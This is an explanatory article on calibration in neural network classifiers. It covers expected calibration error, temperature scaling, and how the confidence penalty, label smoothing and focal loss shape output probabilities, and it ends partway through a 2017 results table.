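# Penalising Confident Outputs in Neural Networks, and Whether Overconfidence Harms Calibration

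## What do confidence and calibration mean for a neural network?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, and gives each class a probability. People who act on the answer usually need the probability too. A hospital might let software report a scan alone at 99% but send it to a radiologist at 70%, which makes sense only if those probabilities match how often the software is right. In many networks the probabilities don't match, and they are often too high. One response is to penalise confident outputs during training. Another is to leave training unchanged and correct the probabilities afterwards. The dispute between these approaches depends on a few definitions and on measurements that have changed considerably since 2017.

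### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Suppose a network that tells cats, dogs and foxes apart gives some photograph the logits 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is 0.87, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A language model does the same arithmetic, with possible next words or word fragments as the classes.

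Entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out the probabilities are across all the classes, whereas confidence uses only one of them. Low entropy means a confident output. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 (about 1.10), when each class has a third. For the photograph, it is about 0.44.

Training adjusts the network's weights, step by step, to lower the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that is higher when the network's predictions are worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.87, about 0.14. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.14.

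### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Calibration is a property of a classifier over many inputs. It can't be checked on a single photograph, because a prediction of "cat" made with confidence 0.87 is either right or wrong. A classifier is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

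To check calibration, researchers take labelled examples that the network has not trained on and sort its predictions into groups of similar confidence, or bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated network lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a wide gap might concern three images or three thousand. The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

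ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For example, a network might make 600 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 400 with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, which means that confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points on average.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish dogs from cats. ECE also ignores the probabilities of every class except the predicted one. That may not matter for sorting photographs, but the paper describes a diagnosis that gives 50% to a benign tumour and 10% to an aggressive cancer, where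 the 10% also needs to be accurate. Because ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, an ECE of 0.07 could come from overconfidence or underconfidence.

The choice of bins can also change the result a great deal, because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If the 400 less confident predictions above had an accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.60, the ECE with two bins would still be 0.07, but a single bin would have a mean confidence of 0.85, an accuracy of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.01. Kumar and colleagues prove that such averaging can lower the measured error but never raise it. They tested a network whose probabilities they had already corrected on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 15 bins, its measured calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

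Finer bins hold fewer predictions each, so the measured accuracy in each bin is noisier, and this noise inflates the measured miscalibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that the inflation is larger for less accurate networks. In one family of networks, changing the number of bins was enough to switch the relation between accuracy and calibration between positive and negative. Bins with equal numbers of predictions work better than bins of equal width. In a test on one image network, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that measures with equal-count bins ranked correction methods more consistently as the number of bins changed (a mean rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.37 for equal widths).

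So ECE is a fair guide to large differences in calibration but is unreliable for small ones. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of equal count. A difference of 0.01 in ECE between papers that bin so differently means very little.

### Two ways to correct the probabilities

Post-hoc calibration adjusts the probabilities of a finished network with held-out data, without retraining it. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction and the accuracy don't change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and raises entropy, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. One picks the temperature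 that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out examples. This search over one number takes a fraction of a second.

Histogram binning is cruder. In its simplest form, it sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with its bin's measured accuracy. In the example of 1,000 predictions, every 0.95 would become 0.90 and every 0.70 would become 0.60. This removes the calibration error completely on the data used for the fit.

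Temperature scaling can't quite do that. If the example comes from a two-class problem, lowering 0.95 to 0.90 takes a temperature of about 1.3, while lowering 0.70 to 0.60 takes about 2.1. The best compromise, near 1.4, gives 0.89 and 0.65 and reduces the ECE from 0.07 to about 0.02. In real networks, too, the correction needed varies with confidence. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, found the widest calibration gaps among the least confident predictions on standard benchmarks, and among moderately confident ones when some classes were much rarer than others. They propose a temperature that varies with a prediction's rank in confidence.

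However, histogram binning needs more data, because it must estimate a separate accuracy for each bin, and it discards differences between predictions in the same bin. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of correction methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. On its largest set of two-class problems, histogram binning with equal-count bins reduced ECE more than any other method, but it ranked last on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, and did worse than no correction. The Brier score also reflects refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and the coarse bins had increased that error. Smooth methods generally beat binning. On ImageNet only two methods did better than temperature scaling, and one of those was an extension of it.

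### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

A 2005 study found that the small neural networks of its day produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues tested the kinds of networks then in use and got a different result. Their clearest comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer image network called a ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

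| Data | Network | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 20 News (news articles) | Deep averaging network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 |

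Most of their networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, on both images and text. The exceptions were on two datasets so easy that the networks made very few errors. Guo and colleagues were most surprised by how well a single temperature worked. They also tried giving each class its own scale and offset, but the fitted scales were nearly equal, so the extra freedom did not help. The main problem with these networks was that their logits were too large for all classes.

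Guo and colleagues tested four possible causes of miscalibration. Adding layers to a ResNet raised its ECE, and so did widening the layers, even though bigger networks tend to make fewer errors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make deep networks easier to train, raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. Weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights during training, improved calibration. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the point of best accuracy, but by 2017 designers were using very little of it. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality. They varied one setting at a time in a few networks and found a correlation between miscalibration and large models trained with little regularisation.

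### Why training keeps raising confidence

They did offer a mechanism, which starts from the cross-entropy loss. With unlimited data, this loss would not harm calibration, because its average is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If 10% of the images that look a certain way are mislabelled or ambiguous, the best output for them is 0.9. But a finite training set typically contains each image once, with one label, and the loss on that image is lowest when the network gives the label a probability of 1.

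Softmax never outputs exactly 1, so a network can always lower its loss on a correctly classified example by becoming more confident. Suppose it already classifies the cat photograph correctly with logits 4, 2 and 0. If training doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 0, the prediction stays the same, but the confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.98 and the loss falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Tripling the original logits reduces the loss to about 0.002. Once a network fits nearly all of its training examples, scaling up the logits is an easy way to keep lowering the loss. But the network still misclassifies some new images, and the same scaling can increase the loss on those. If the photograph had shown a dog, doubling the logits would have raised the loss from 2.14 to 4.02.

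*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a straight boundary can divide without error, its weights grow forever, because no finite weights minimise the loss. The direction of the weights settles, very slowly, on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A wider margin tends to improve accuracy, which helps to explain why practitioners gain from training long after the training error has reached zero, even while the loss on held-out data climbs. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its test loss rose because the probabilities it assigned to the classes got worse.

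Even models too small to memorise their training data can be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved this for logistic regression, which is in effect a two-class softmax classifier with no hidden layers. The conditions were favourable: a logistic model generated the labels, so the classifier had the right form, and the number of examples n was far larger than the number of weights d. The classifier was still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly a constant times d/n, so doubling the data roughly halves the gap but leaves the classifier overconfident. The overconfidence was plain to see in the paper's simulation, where d was 100 and n was 2,000.

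The classifier is overconfident because its weights, fitted to finite data, point in a slightly wrong direction, so its output doesn't reflect part of what determines the label. Among inputs that get a 0.9, this missing part raises the true probability for some and lowers it for others. The probability can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall much further, so the average true probability is below 0.9.

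The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, no weight decay or other regularisation, and d and n growing together. It does not quantify how much of a ResNet's ECE of 0.165 comes from this source. The result also depends on the output function. Bai and colleagues constructed an alternative to the logistic function under which the fitted classifier is underconfident over part of the range. Still, if a model this small and well specified is overconfident, network size can't be the whole cause.

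### How far the 2017 picture still holds

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, although the 2017 results had suggested that calibration would worsen as networks got bigger and more accurate. The best calibrated families were the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies to images a design first made for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors at the core of a ResNet. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images, as in 2017, but the differences between families were bigger. The amount of data used for pretraining, the first round of training on a large general collection, made no consistent difference. One ResNet-type model had the same ECE after temperature scaling,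 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explained the differences between families, mostly because they had ruled out the other explanations they tested.

More recent models have moved further from overconfidence, and some are now underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured the calibration of six image models on ImageNet and found that the three newest (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, image augmentation and regularisation (restraints on training, such as weight decay) as possible causes of the underconfidence.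 They did not try to separate these causes, which would have been hard with only one trained model per design.

Older architectures can be underconfident too. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain scans, found underconfidence in both a ViT and a 50-layer ResNet. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, cut their ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02 or less. As in 2017, raw probabilities are often miscalibrated, and a single temperature corrects most of the error on familiar data. But whether a model is overconfident or underconfident now depends on its architecture and training, so it has to be measured.

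Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident matters most when the data change. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, accuracy drops faster than confidence. This makes an overconfident network's calibration worse, but can improve an underconfident network's calibration. Hekler and colleagues saw the ECE of the three newest models fall as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence in advance. At the two most severe levels of corruption, it left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction.

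*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found a related problem in chest X-rays. It fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 to two underconfident networks on one collection, then applied those temperatures to a second collection. The expected calibration error (ECE) changed little and in no consistent direction. Confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases, which covered two networks under two conditions each.

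## How does the confidence penalty work, and how does it differ from label smoothing?

Late in training, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its logits, which also makes it more confident. The confidence penalty counters this by adding a term to the loss that penalises confident, low-entropy outputs. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tested it on large networks for images, text and speech in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. They compared it throughout with label smoothing, an older method that softens the training labels. The two losses look nearly the same when written out, but they can lead to very different outputs.

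### Where the idea came from

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the most spread-out probability distribution consistent with that knowledge. If you know only that a die has six faces, each face gets a probability of 1/6. If you also know that its rolls average 4.5, the high faces get more, but only as much as that average requires. A more confident distribution would claim knowledge you don't have. Pereyra and colleagues point out that this maximum entropy principle already underlies simple classifiers. Cross-entropy training of a softmax classifier with no hidden layers finds the highest-entropy model that reproduces certain averages in the training data.

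Entropy was later used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program's policy is a probability distribution over the actions it can take. If one action happens to be rewarded early, training can assign all the probability to that action before the program has properly tried the others. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added entropy maximisation to REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more probable. They used the combination to search for the optima of test functions, and it did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks.

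Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an entropy bonus with deep networks. They adjusted the weights in the direction

∇ ln π(a|s) · (R − V(s)) + β ∇H(π(s))

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, V(s) is the reward that the network expected, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term makes an action more probable if it did better than expected. The second raises the entropy H of the policy, with a strength of β. Mnih and colleagues found that the bonus improved exploration, because it discouraged policies from settling too early on a single mediocre action.

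*A global optimization technique for statistical classifier design* (Miller, Rao and colleagues, 1996) also made early use of entropy in classification, to avoid the poor local minima where small networks tend to get stuck during training. The same team describes the method in *An Information-theoretic Learning Algorithm for Neural Network Classification*. It minimises β times the expected error, minus the entropy. At first β is zero, and the best classifier assigns every input to all classes with equal probability. Then β grows by 5–10% at a time until the assignments become all-or-nothing. On a set of noisy waveforms, a classifier with four hidden units reached a test error of 13%, against 35% for a standard design of the same size.

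This early method ends at zero entropy, so its entropy term guides the search but doesn't limit the final confidence. The method also didn't prevent overfitting, since with 30 hidden units the training error fell to 2.8% while the test error was 16.7%. Pereyra and colleagues used the entropy term for a different purpose and kept it active until the end of training.

### The loss and its gradient

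For one training example, the loss is

L = −ln p_y − β H(p)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class, H(p) is the entropy of the network's output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. Take the photograph of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 0. Its cross-entropy is 0.14 and its entropy 0.44, so with a β of 0.5 the loss is 0.14 − 0.22 = −0.08. Doubling the logits lowers the cross-entropy to 0.02, but it also lowers the entropy to 0.09, and the loss rises to −0.03. Scaling up the logits no longer pays.

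The gradient on the logits shows how training responds at any other output. For the cross-entropy term, the gradient on logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the entropy term, start from the softmax, where raising logit i changes the probability of class j by pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ) per unit (δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same class, and 0 otherwise). Then

∂H/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ (ln pⱼ + 1) pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ) = pᵢ(−ln pᵢ − H)

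The quantity −ln pᵢ is large for improbable classes, and H is its average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Raising a logit therefore increases the entropy if the class is less probable than this average implies, and reduces it if the class is more probable. The full gradient is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ − β pᵢ(−ln pᵢ − H)

Suppose that a network outputs 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the first class is correct, and β is 0.5. The entropy is 0.375.

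| Class | Probability | Gradient from the label | Gradient from the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 | −0.100 | +0.121 | +0.021 |
| 2 | 0.08 | +0.080 | −0.086 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 0.02 | +0.020 | −0.035 | −0.015 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Cross-entropy alone would raise the first logit, which belongs to the correct class. With the penalty, the total gradient for that logit is positive, so training lowers it even though the network's answer was right. At this output, any β above about 0.41 has that effect. The penalty column would be the same if the second class were correct, because the entropy of an output doesn't depend on the label.

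### The confidence at which the loss is lowest

If the network keeps lowering its confidence on this example, it eventually reaches a point where the label and the penalty balance. To find it, let p be the probability of the correct class. For any given p, the entropy is highest when the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally, so each gets q = (1 − p)/(K − 1). Substituting these values into the gradient on the correct logit gives

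∂L/∂z_y = (1 − p)(β p ln(p/q) − 1)

This is zero when

p ln(p/q) = 1/β

The loss has no other minimum. With three classes and a β of 0.5, the solution is p = 0.84, which is why training pushed the 0.90 down. The formula assumes that the label is certain and that the network can produce any output for this example. A large network that has memorised its training set comes close to meeting these conditions.

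The result depends heavily on β and also on the number of classes. Label smoothing, in the last row, is much steadier.

| Loss | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | 10,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

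The maximum possible entropy rises with the number of classes, so the same β leads to lower confidence with more classes. A β that suits ten classes therefore may not suit a thousand.

Both ends of this range occur in practice. Pereyra and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on each task and kept the one that worked best, which was 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9996 when the label is certain, so the penalty barely limits confidence. A weak penalty like this mostly slows the rise in confidence during training. At a confidence of 0.90, with the remaining probability split equally among the other nine classes, it cancels about 40% of the gradient from the label.

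On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best β was 1, which makes the loss on a single known digit lowest at a confidence of 0.48. The network classified about 99% of the test digits correctly, so it would be extremely underconfident if its outputs came near that minimum. In Pereyra and colleagues' plots of the probabilities on validation images, a network trained with dropout, which regularises by switching off random units, gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, while the penalised network's were much more spread out. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the best β was 2, which makes the loss on a single known next word lowest at a confidence of about 0.07.

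### Annealed and thresholded versions

A penalty that acts from the first step can slow training, since a new network has to become more confident to learn anything. In reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus is meant to hold confidence back early. In classification, Pereyra and colleagues wanted quick convergence first and protection against overfitting later. One way to get both is to anneal the penalty by starting with a small β and increasing it during training. Miller and colleagues' method uses the opposite schedule, in which the entropy matters most at the beginning and then fades.

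The other way is to penalise an output only while its entropy is below a threshold Γ:

L = −ln p_y + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

While the entropy is above Γ, the second term is zero and the network trains on cross-entropy alone. Below Γ, the penalty acts at full strength. With ten classes and a β of 1, the loss with the plain penalty is lowest at a confidence of 0.48, where the entropy is 1.84. A threshold of 0.5 moves the minimum to a confidence of 0.91, where the entropy equals the threshold, because going higher would trigger the penalty and going lower would raise the cross-entropy. The threshold then determines the final confidence, as long as β is large enough to keep the entropy from falling below it.

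In early experiments, Pereyra and colleagues found that thresholding seemed to speed up convergence but added a second number to tune. The penalty without a threshold did about as well in most cases, so they used it for most of their experiments.

### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, started from the same worry about ever-growing logits. They thought the network might overfit and might lose its ability to adapt, because the gaps between logits keep growing while the gradient on each logit can't exceed 1 in size.

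Their remedy changes the label and keeps the cross-entropy. A share ε of the probability goes to all K classes equally, and the target for class k becomes

q′ₖ = (1 − ε) yₖ + ε/K

With ten classes and an ε of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Training on these targets is equivalent, on average, to replacing each label with a random one 10% of the time. The random label can also come from another fixed distribution, such as the class frequencies, a version that Pereyra and colleagues also tested.

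Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the best confidence with label smoothing is 1 − ε + ε/K. This is why the last row of the table is steady. With ten classes, the penalty would need a β of 0.24 to give the same confidence of 0.91.

Szegedy and colleagues came close to proposing the confidence penalty. They noted that negative entropy could also measure how far an output is from uniform, and that this would not be equivalent to label smoothing, but they had not tried it.

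### Two directions of the same divergence

The difference between these two measures is one of direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution a from a distribution b is

KL(a‖b) = Σₖ aₖ ln(aₖ/bₖ)

It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each class 1/K. Working out the divergence in both directions gives

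KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p)

KL(u‖p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

KL(p‖u) is the negative entropy of p plus a constant, so adding β KL(p‖u) to the cross-entropy gives the confidence penalty. KL(u‖p) is, up to a constant, the cross-entropy against uniform labels, so label smoothing amounts to (1 − ε) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus ε KL(u‖p). Pereyra and colleagues noticed this relation, but they print the label-smoothing divergence and the threshold term with minus signs, which would reward confident outputs. Both should have plus signs. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) gives both divergences the correct sign.

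The direction of the KL divergence matters most for improbable classes. For the output 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, KL(p‖u) is 0.72 and KL(u‖p) is 1.08. If nearly all of the third class's probability moves to the second, leaving the third with one in a million, KL(p‖u) rises only to 0.77, but KL(u‖p) rises to 4.31. As the third probability approaches zero, KL(u‖p) grows without limit. KL(p‖u) multiplies each class's logarithm by that class's probability, so a class with probability near zero contributes almost nothing. The label smoothing term, which uses KL(u‖p), is therefore infinite when any class has zero probability, while the confidence penalty, which uses KL(p‖u), stays finite.

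Meister and colleagues think this matters for language generation, where a model should be able to rule out ungrammatical continuations. They compared translation models of nearly equal entropy and measured the share of words given a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), which was 38% with label smoothing and 54% with the confidence penalty. Below e⁻¹⁵, the shares were 0.0% and 0.7%, so the penalty made extremely small probabilities only slightly more common.

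The penalised loss is lowest when every wrong class gets some probability, so the penalty does not favour zeros. Softmax never outputs exactly zero in any case. When β is small and the label is certain, each wrong class gets a probability of about e^(−1/β), which is 0.000045 for a β of 0.1. Label smoothing of 0.1 gives each wrong class 0.01 if there are ten of them, or about 220 times as much.

During training, label smoothing can raise the logits of plausible and absurd wrong classes almost equally, while the confidence penalty barely affects the absurd ones. An example that Pereyra and colleagues used for another purpose shows this difference. Given a picture of a BMW, a network assigns a probability of 10⁻³ to "Audi" and 10⁻⁹ to "carrot". Those small probabilities are part of what the network has learned, because they show which mistakes would be reasonable. Suppose there are ten classes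 and "BMW" has nearly all the remaining probability. Label smoothing of 0.1 raises the logit of "Audi" with a force of 0.009 and that of "carrot" with a force of 0.010. With a β of 1, the penalty's entropy term raises them with forces of 0.007 and 0.00000002.

The two methods also respond differently to very large logits. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proves that, up to a constant, KL(u‖p) stays within ln K of the average gap between the largest logit and each of the logits. Label smoothing is therefore roughly a linear penalty on those gaps and keeps growing with them. KL(p‖u) cannot exceed ln K, because entropy can't be negative, so the confidence penalty levels off and its gradient fades. At a confidence of 0.9999 with ten classes, label smoothing of 0.1 gives a net gradient of 0.09 pushing the largest logit down. With a β of 0.1, the confidence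 penalty still outweighs the label's upward push, but the net downward gradient is more than 6,000 times smaller, so a network that has become very confident would take a long time to become less so.

Despite these differences, the two losses share a purpose. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) relates both to the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping the information that helps predict the label. In the usual version for neural networks, one term of the loss rewards correct prediction and another penalises the compressed representation's divergence from a fixed distribution. If the representation is the network's output, the confidence penalty differs from this loss only in the order of a logarithm and an average. Label smoothing also reverses the direction of the divergence. Kudo proves that label smoothing can still reach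 the best trade-offs between compression and prediction on the training data, provided that the network is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. In Kudo's tests on data with conflicting labels, label smoothing was not always optimal.

### A family that contains both

Meister and colleagues connected the two directions with a continuous family of penalties. Each member mixes the uniform distribution with the network's output in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1, and compares the entropy of the mixture with the average entropy of its parts:

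J_α(u‖p) = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

A mixture of two different distributions always has higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so J_α is positive unless the output is uniform. J_α approaches KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, as α approaches 0, and KL(u‖p), label smoothing, as α approaches 1. At α = 0.5, it is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. For output probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, J_α is 0.72 near α = 0, 0.77 at α = 0.5 and 1.08 near α = 1.

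When α is between 0 and 1, J_α doesn't always lie between its values at 0 and 1. Meister and colleagues give outputs for which J_α rises and falls as α changes, and they prove only that it stays between zero and the sum of the two KL divergences. They also prove that J_α is finite for every output when α is below 1, so only label smoothing (α = 1) can give an infinite penalty to an output containing a zero probability.

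Researchers can use this family to separate a penalty's form (α) from its strength (β). Comparing penalties at equal β would be misleading, because KL(u‖p) is often much larger than KL(p‖u) for confident outputs. Meister and colleagues therefore tuned α and β together, and found that translation quality depended more on the trained model's entropy than on α.

### Why the form of the penalty may matter little for accuracy

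There is a theoretical reason to expect something similar in simpler classifiers. The calculations so far treat each example alone, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies linear classifiers whose loss includes a convex penalty on the logits (one whose slope never decreases), with label smoothing as the main example. Soudry and colleagues proved that without such a penalty, the weights can grow forever while their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. With the penalty, each example's loss is lowest at a finite logit. In a two-class problem with label smoothing of 0.1, that logit is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

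A linear classifier generally can't give every example exactly this logit, so training clusters the logits around it as tightly as possible. Beck and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the weights then point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 method for finding the direction in which the class averages are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. The direction of the weights determines the predicted class, and their length determines the model's confidence.

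In simulations with two classes and heavy-tailed noise, adding a penalty abruptly changed the direction of the weights, but strengthening the penalty then changed the direction little, especially when the noise was close to normal. The length of the weights depended strongly on the penalty's strength. In this setting, tuning the penalty therefore mostly changes the model's confidence, while its accuracy stays about the same.

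Beck and colleagues list the confidence penalty among the methods of this kind, but their proofs don't quite cover it. In a two-class problem, negative entropy stops being convex in the logit once confidence passes about 0.82. The penalised loss still has a single finite minimum for each example, so similar clustering seems likely.

### Focal loss

Focal loss has no visible entropy term. Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for detecting objects in images. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network fits an example better:

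L_f = −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y

With γ at 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ at 2, an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, argue that this acts as an entropy bonus. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp. Substituting this into the loss, and then extending the sum from the correct class to all classes, gives

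L_f ≥ −ln p_y − γ H(p)

The right-hand side is the confidence penalty's loss with β equal to γ.

The inequality is correct, but it only gives a lower bound on focal loss, and a loss and its lower bound can have their minimums at quite different confidences. With ten classes and a γ of 1, the bound is lowest at a confidence of 0.48, where it is −1.10. Focal loss at that point is 0.39, and it continues to fall until it reaches zero at full confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, with ordinary labels, minimising focal loss leads to full confidence, just as minimising cross-entropy does.

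What focal loss does change is the gradient. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies the gradient by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ at 2, this factor is 1.22 when p is 0.1, 0.60 when p is 0.5 and 0.03 when p is 0.9. The network learns somewhat faster from examples it gets badly wrong and almost stops learning from those it fits well. But the factor is never negative, so focal loss never lowers the logit of a correct class, as the confidence penalty did in the example with 0.90. It only removes most of the incentive to keep raising it. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues saw the effect in the last layer. Its weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but late in training the order reversed.

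Mukhoti and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing γ. They choose a probability above which the gradient should be weaker than with cross-entropy, then solve g = 1 for γ at that probability. A probability of 0.2 gives a γ of about 4.9.

The restraint is stronger when labels are uncertain. In a two-class problem where 90% of a group of similar images belong to one class, the best output for cross-entropy is 0.90. A confidence penalty with a β of 0.1 lowers it to 0.88, and label smoothing of 0.1 lowers it to 0.86. Focal loss lowers it to 0.77 when γ is 1 and to 0.69 when γ is 2. All three methods therefore favour underconfident outputs here, even with unlimited data.

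## Does penalising confidence make networks more accurate?

A penalty that makes outputs underconfident can still make a network more accurate, because it may keep the network from memorising its training examples. The gains are usually small, and shrink when the network has plenty of data or other regularisation. Label smoothing, which helps about as much, became the standard method.

### The six benchmarks of 2017

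Pereyra and colleagues presented their results at a 2017 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested both methods on existing networks for six tasks and changed no settings except the strength of the penalty or the smoothing.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Error, % | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Error, % | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
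| Penn Treebank (next word) | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
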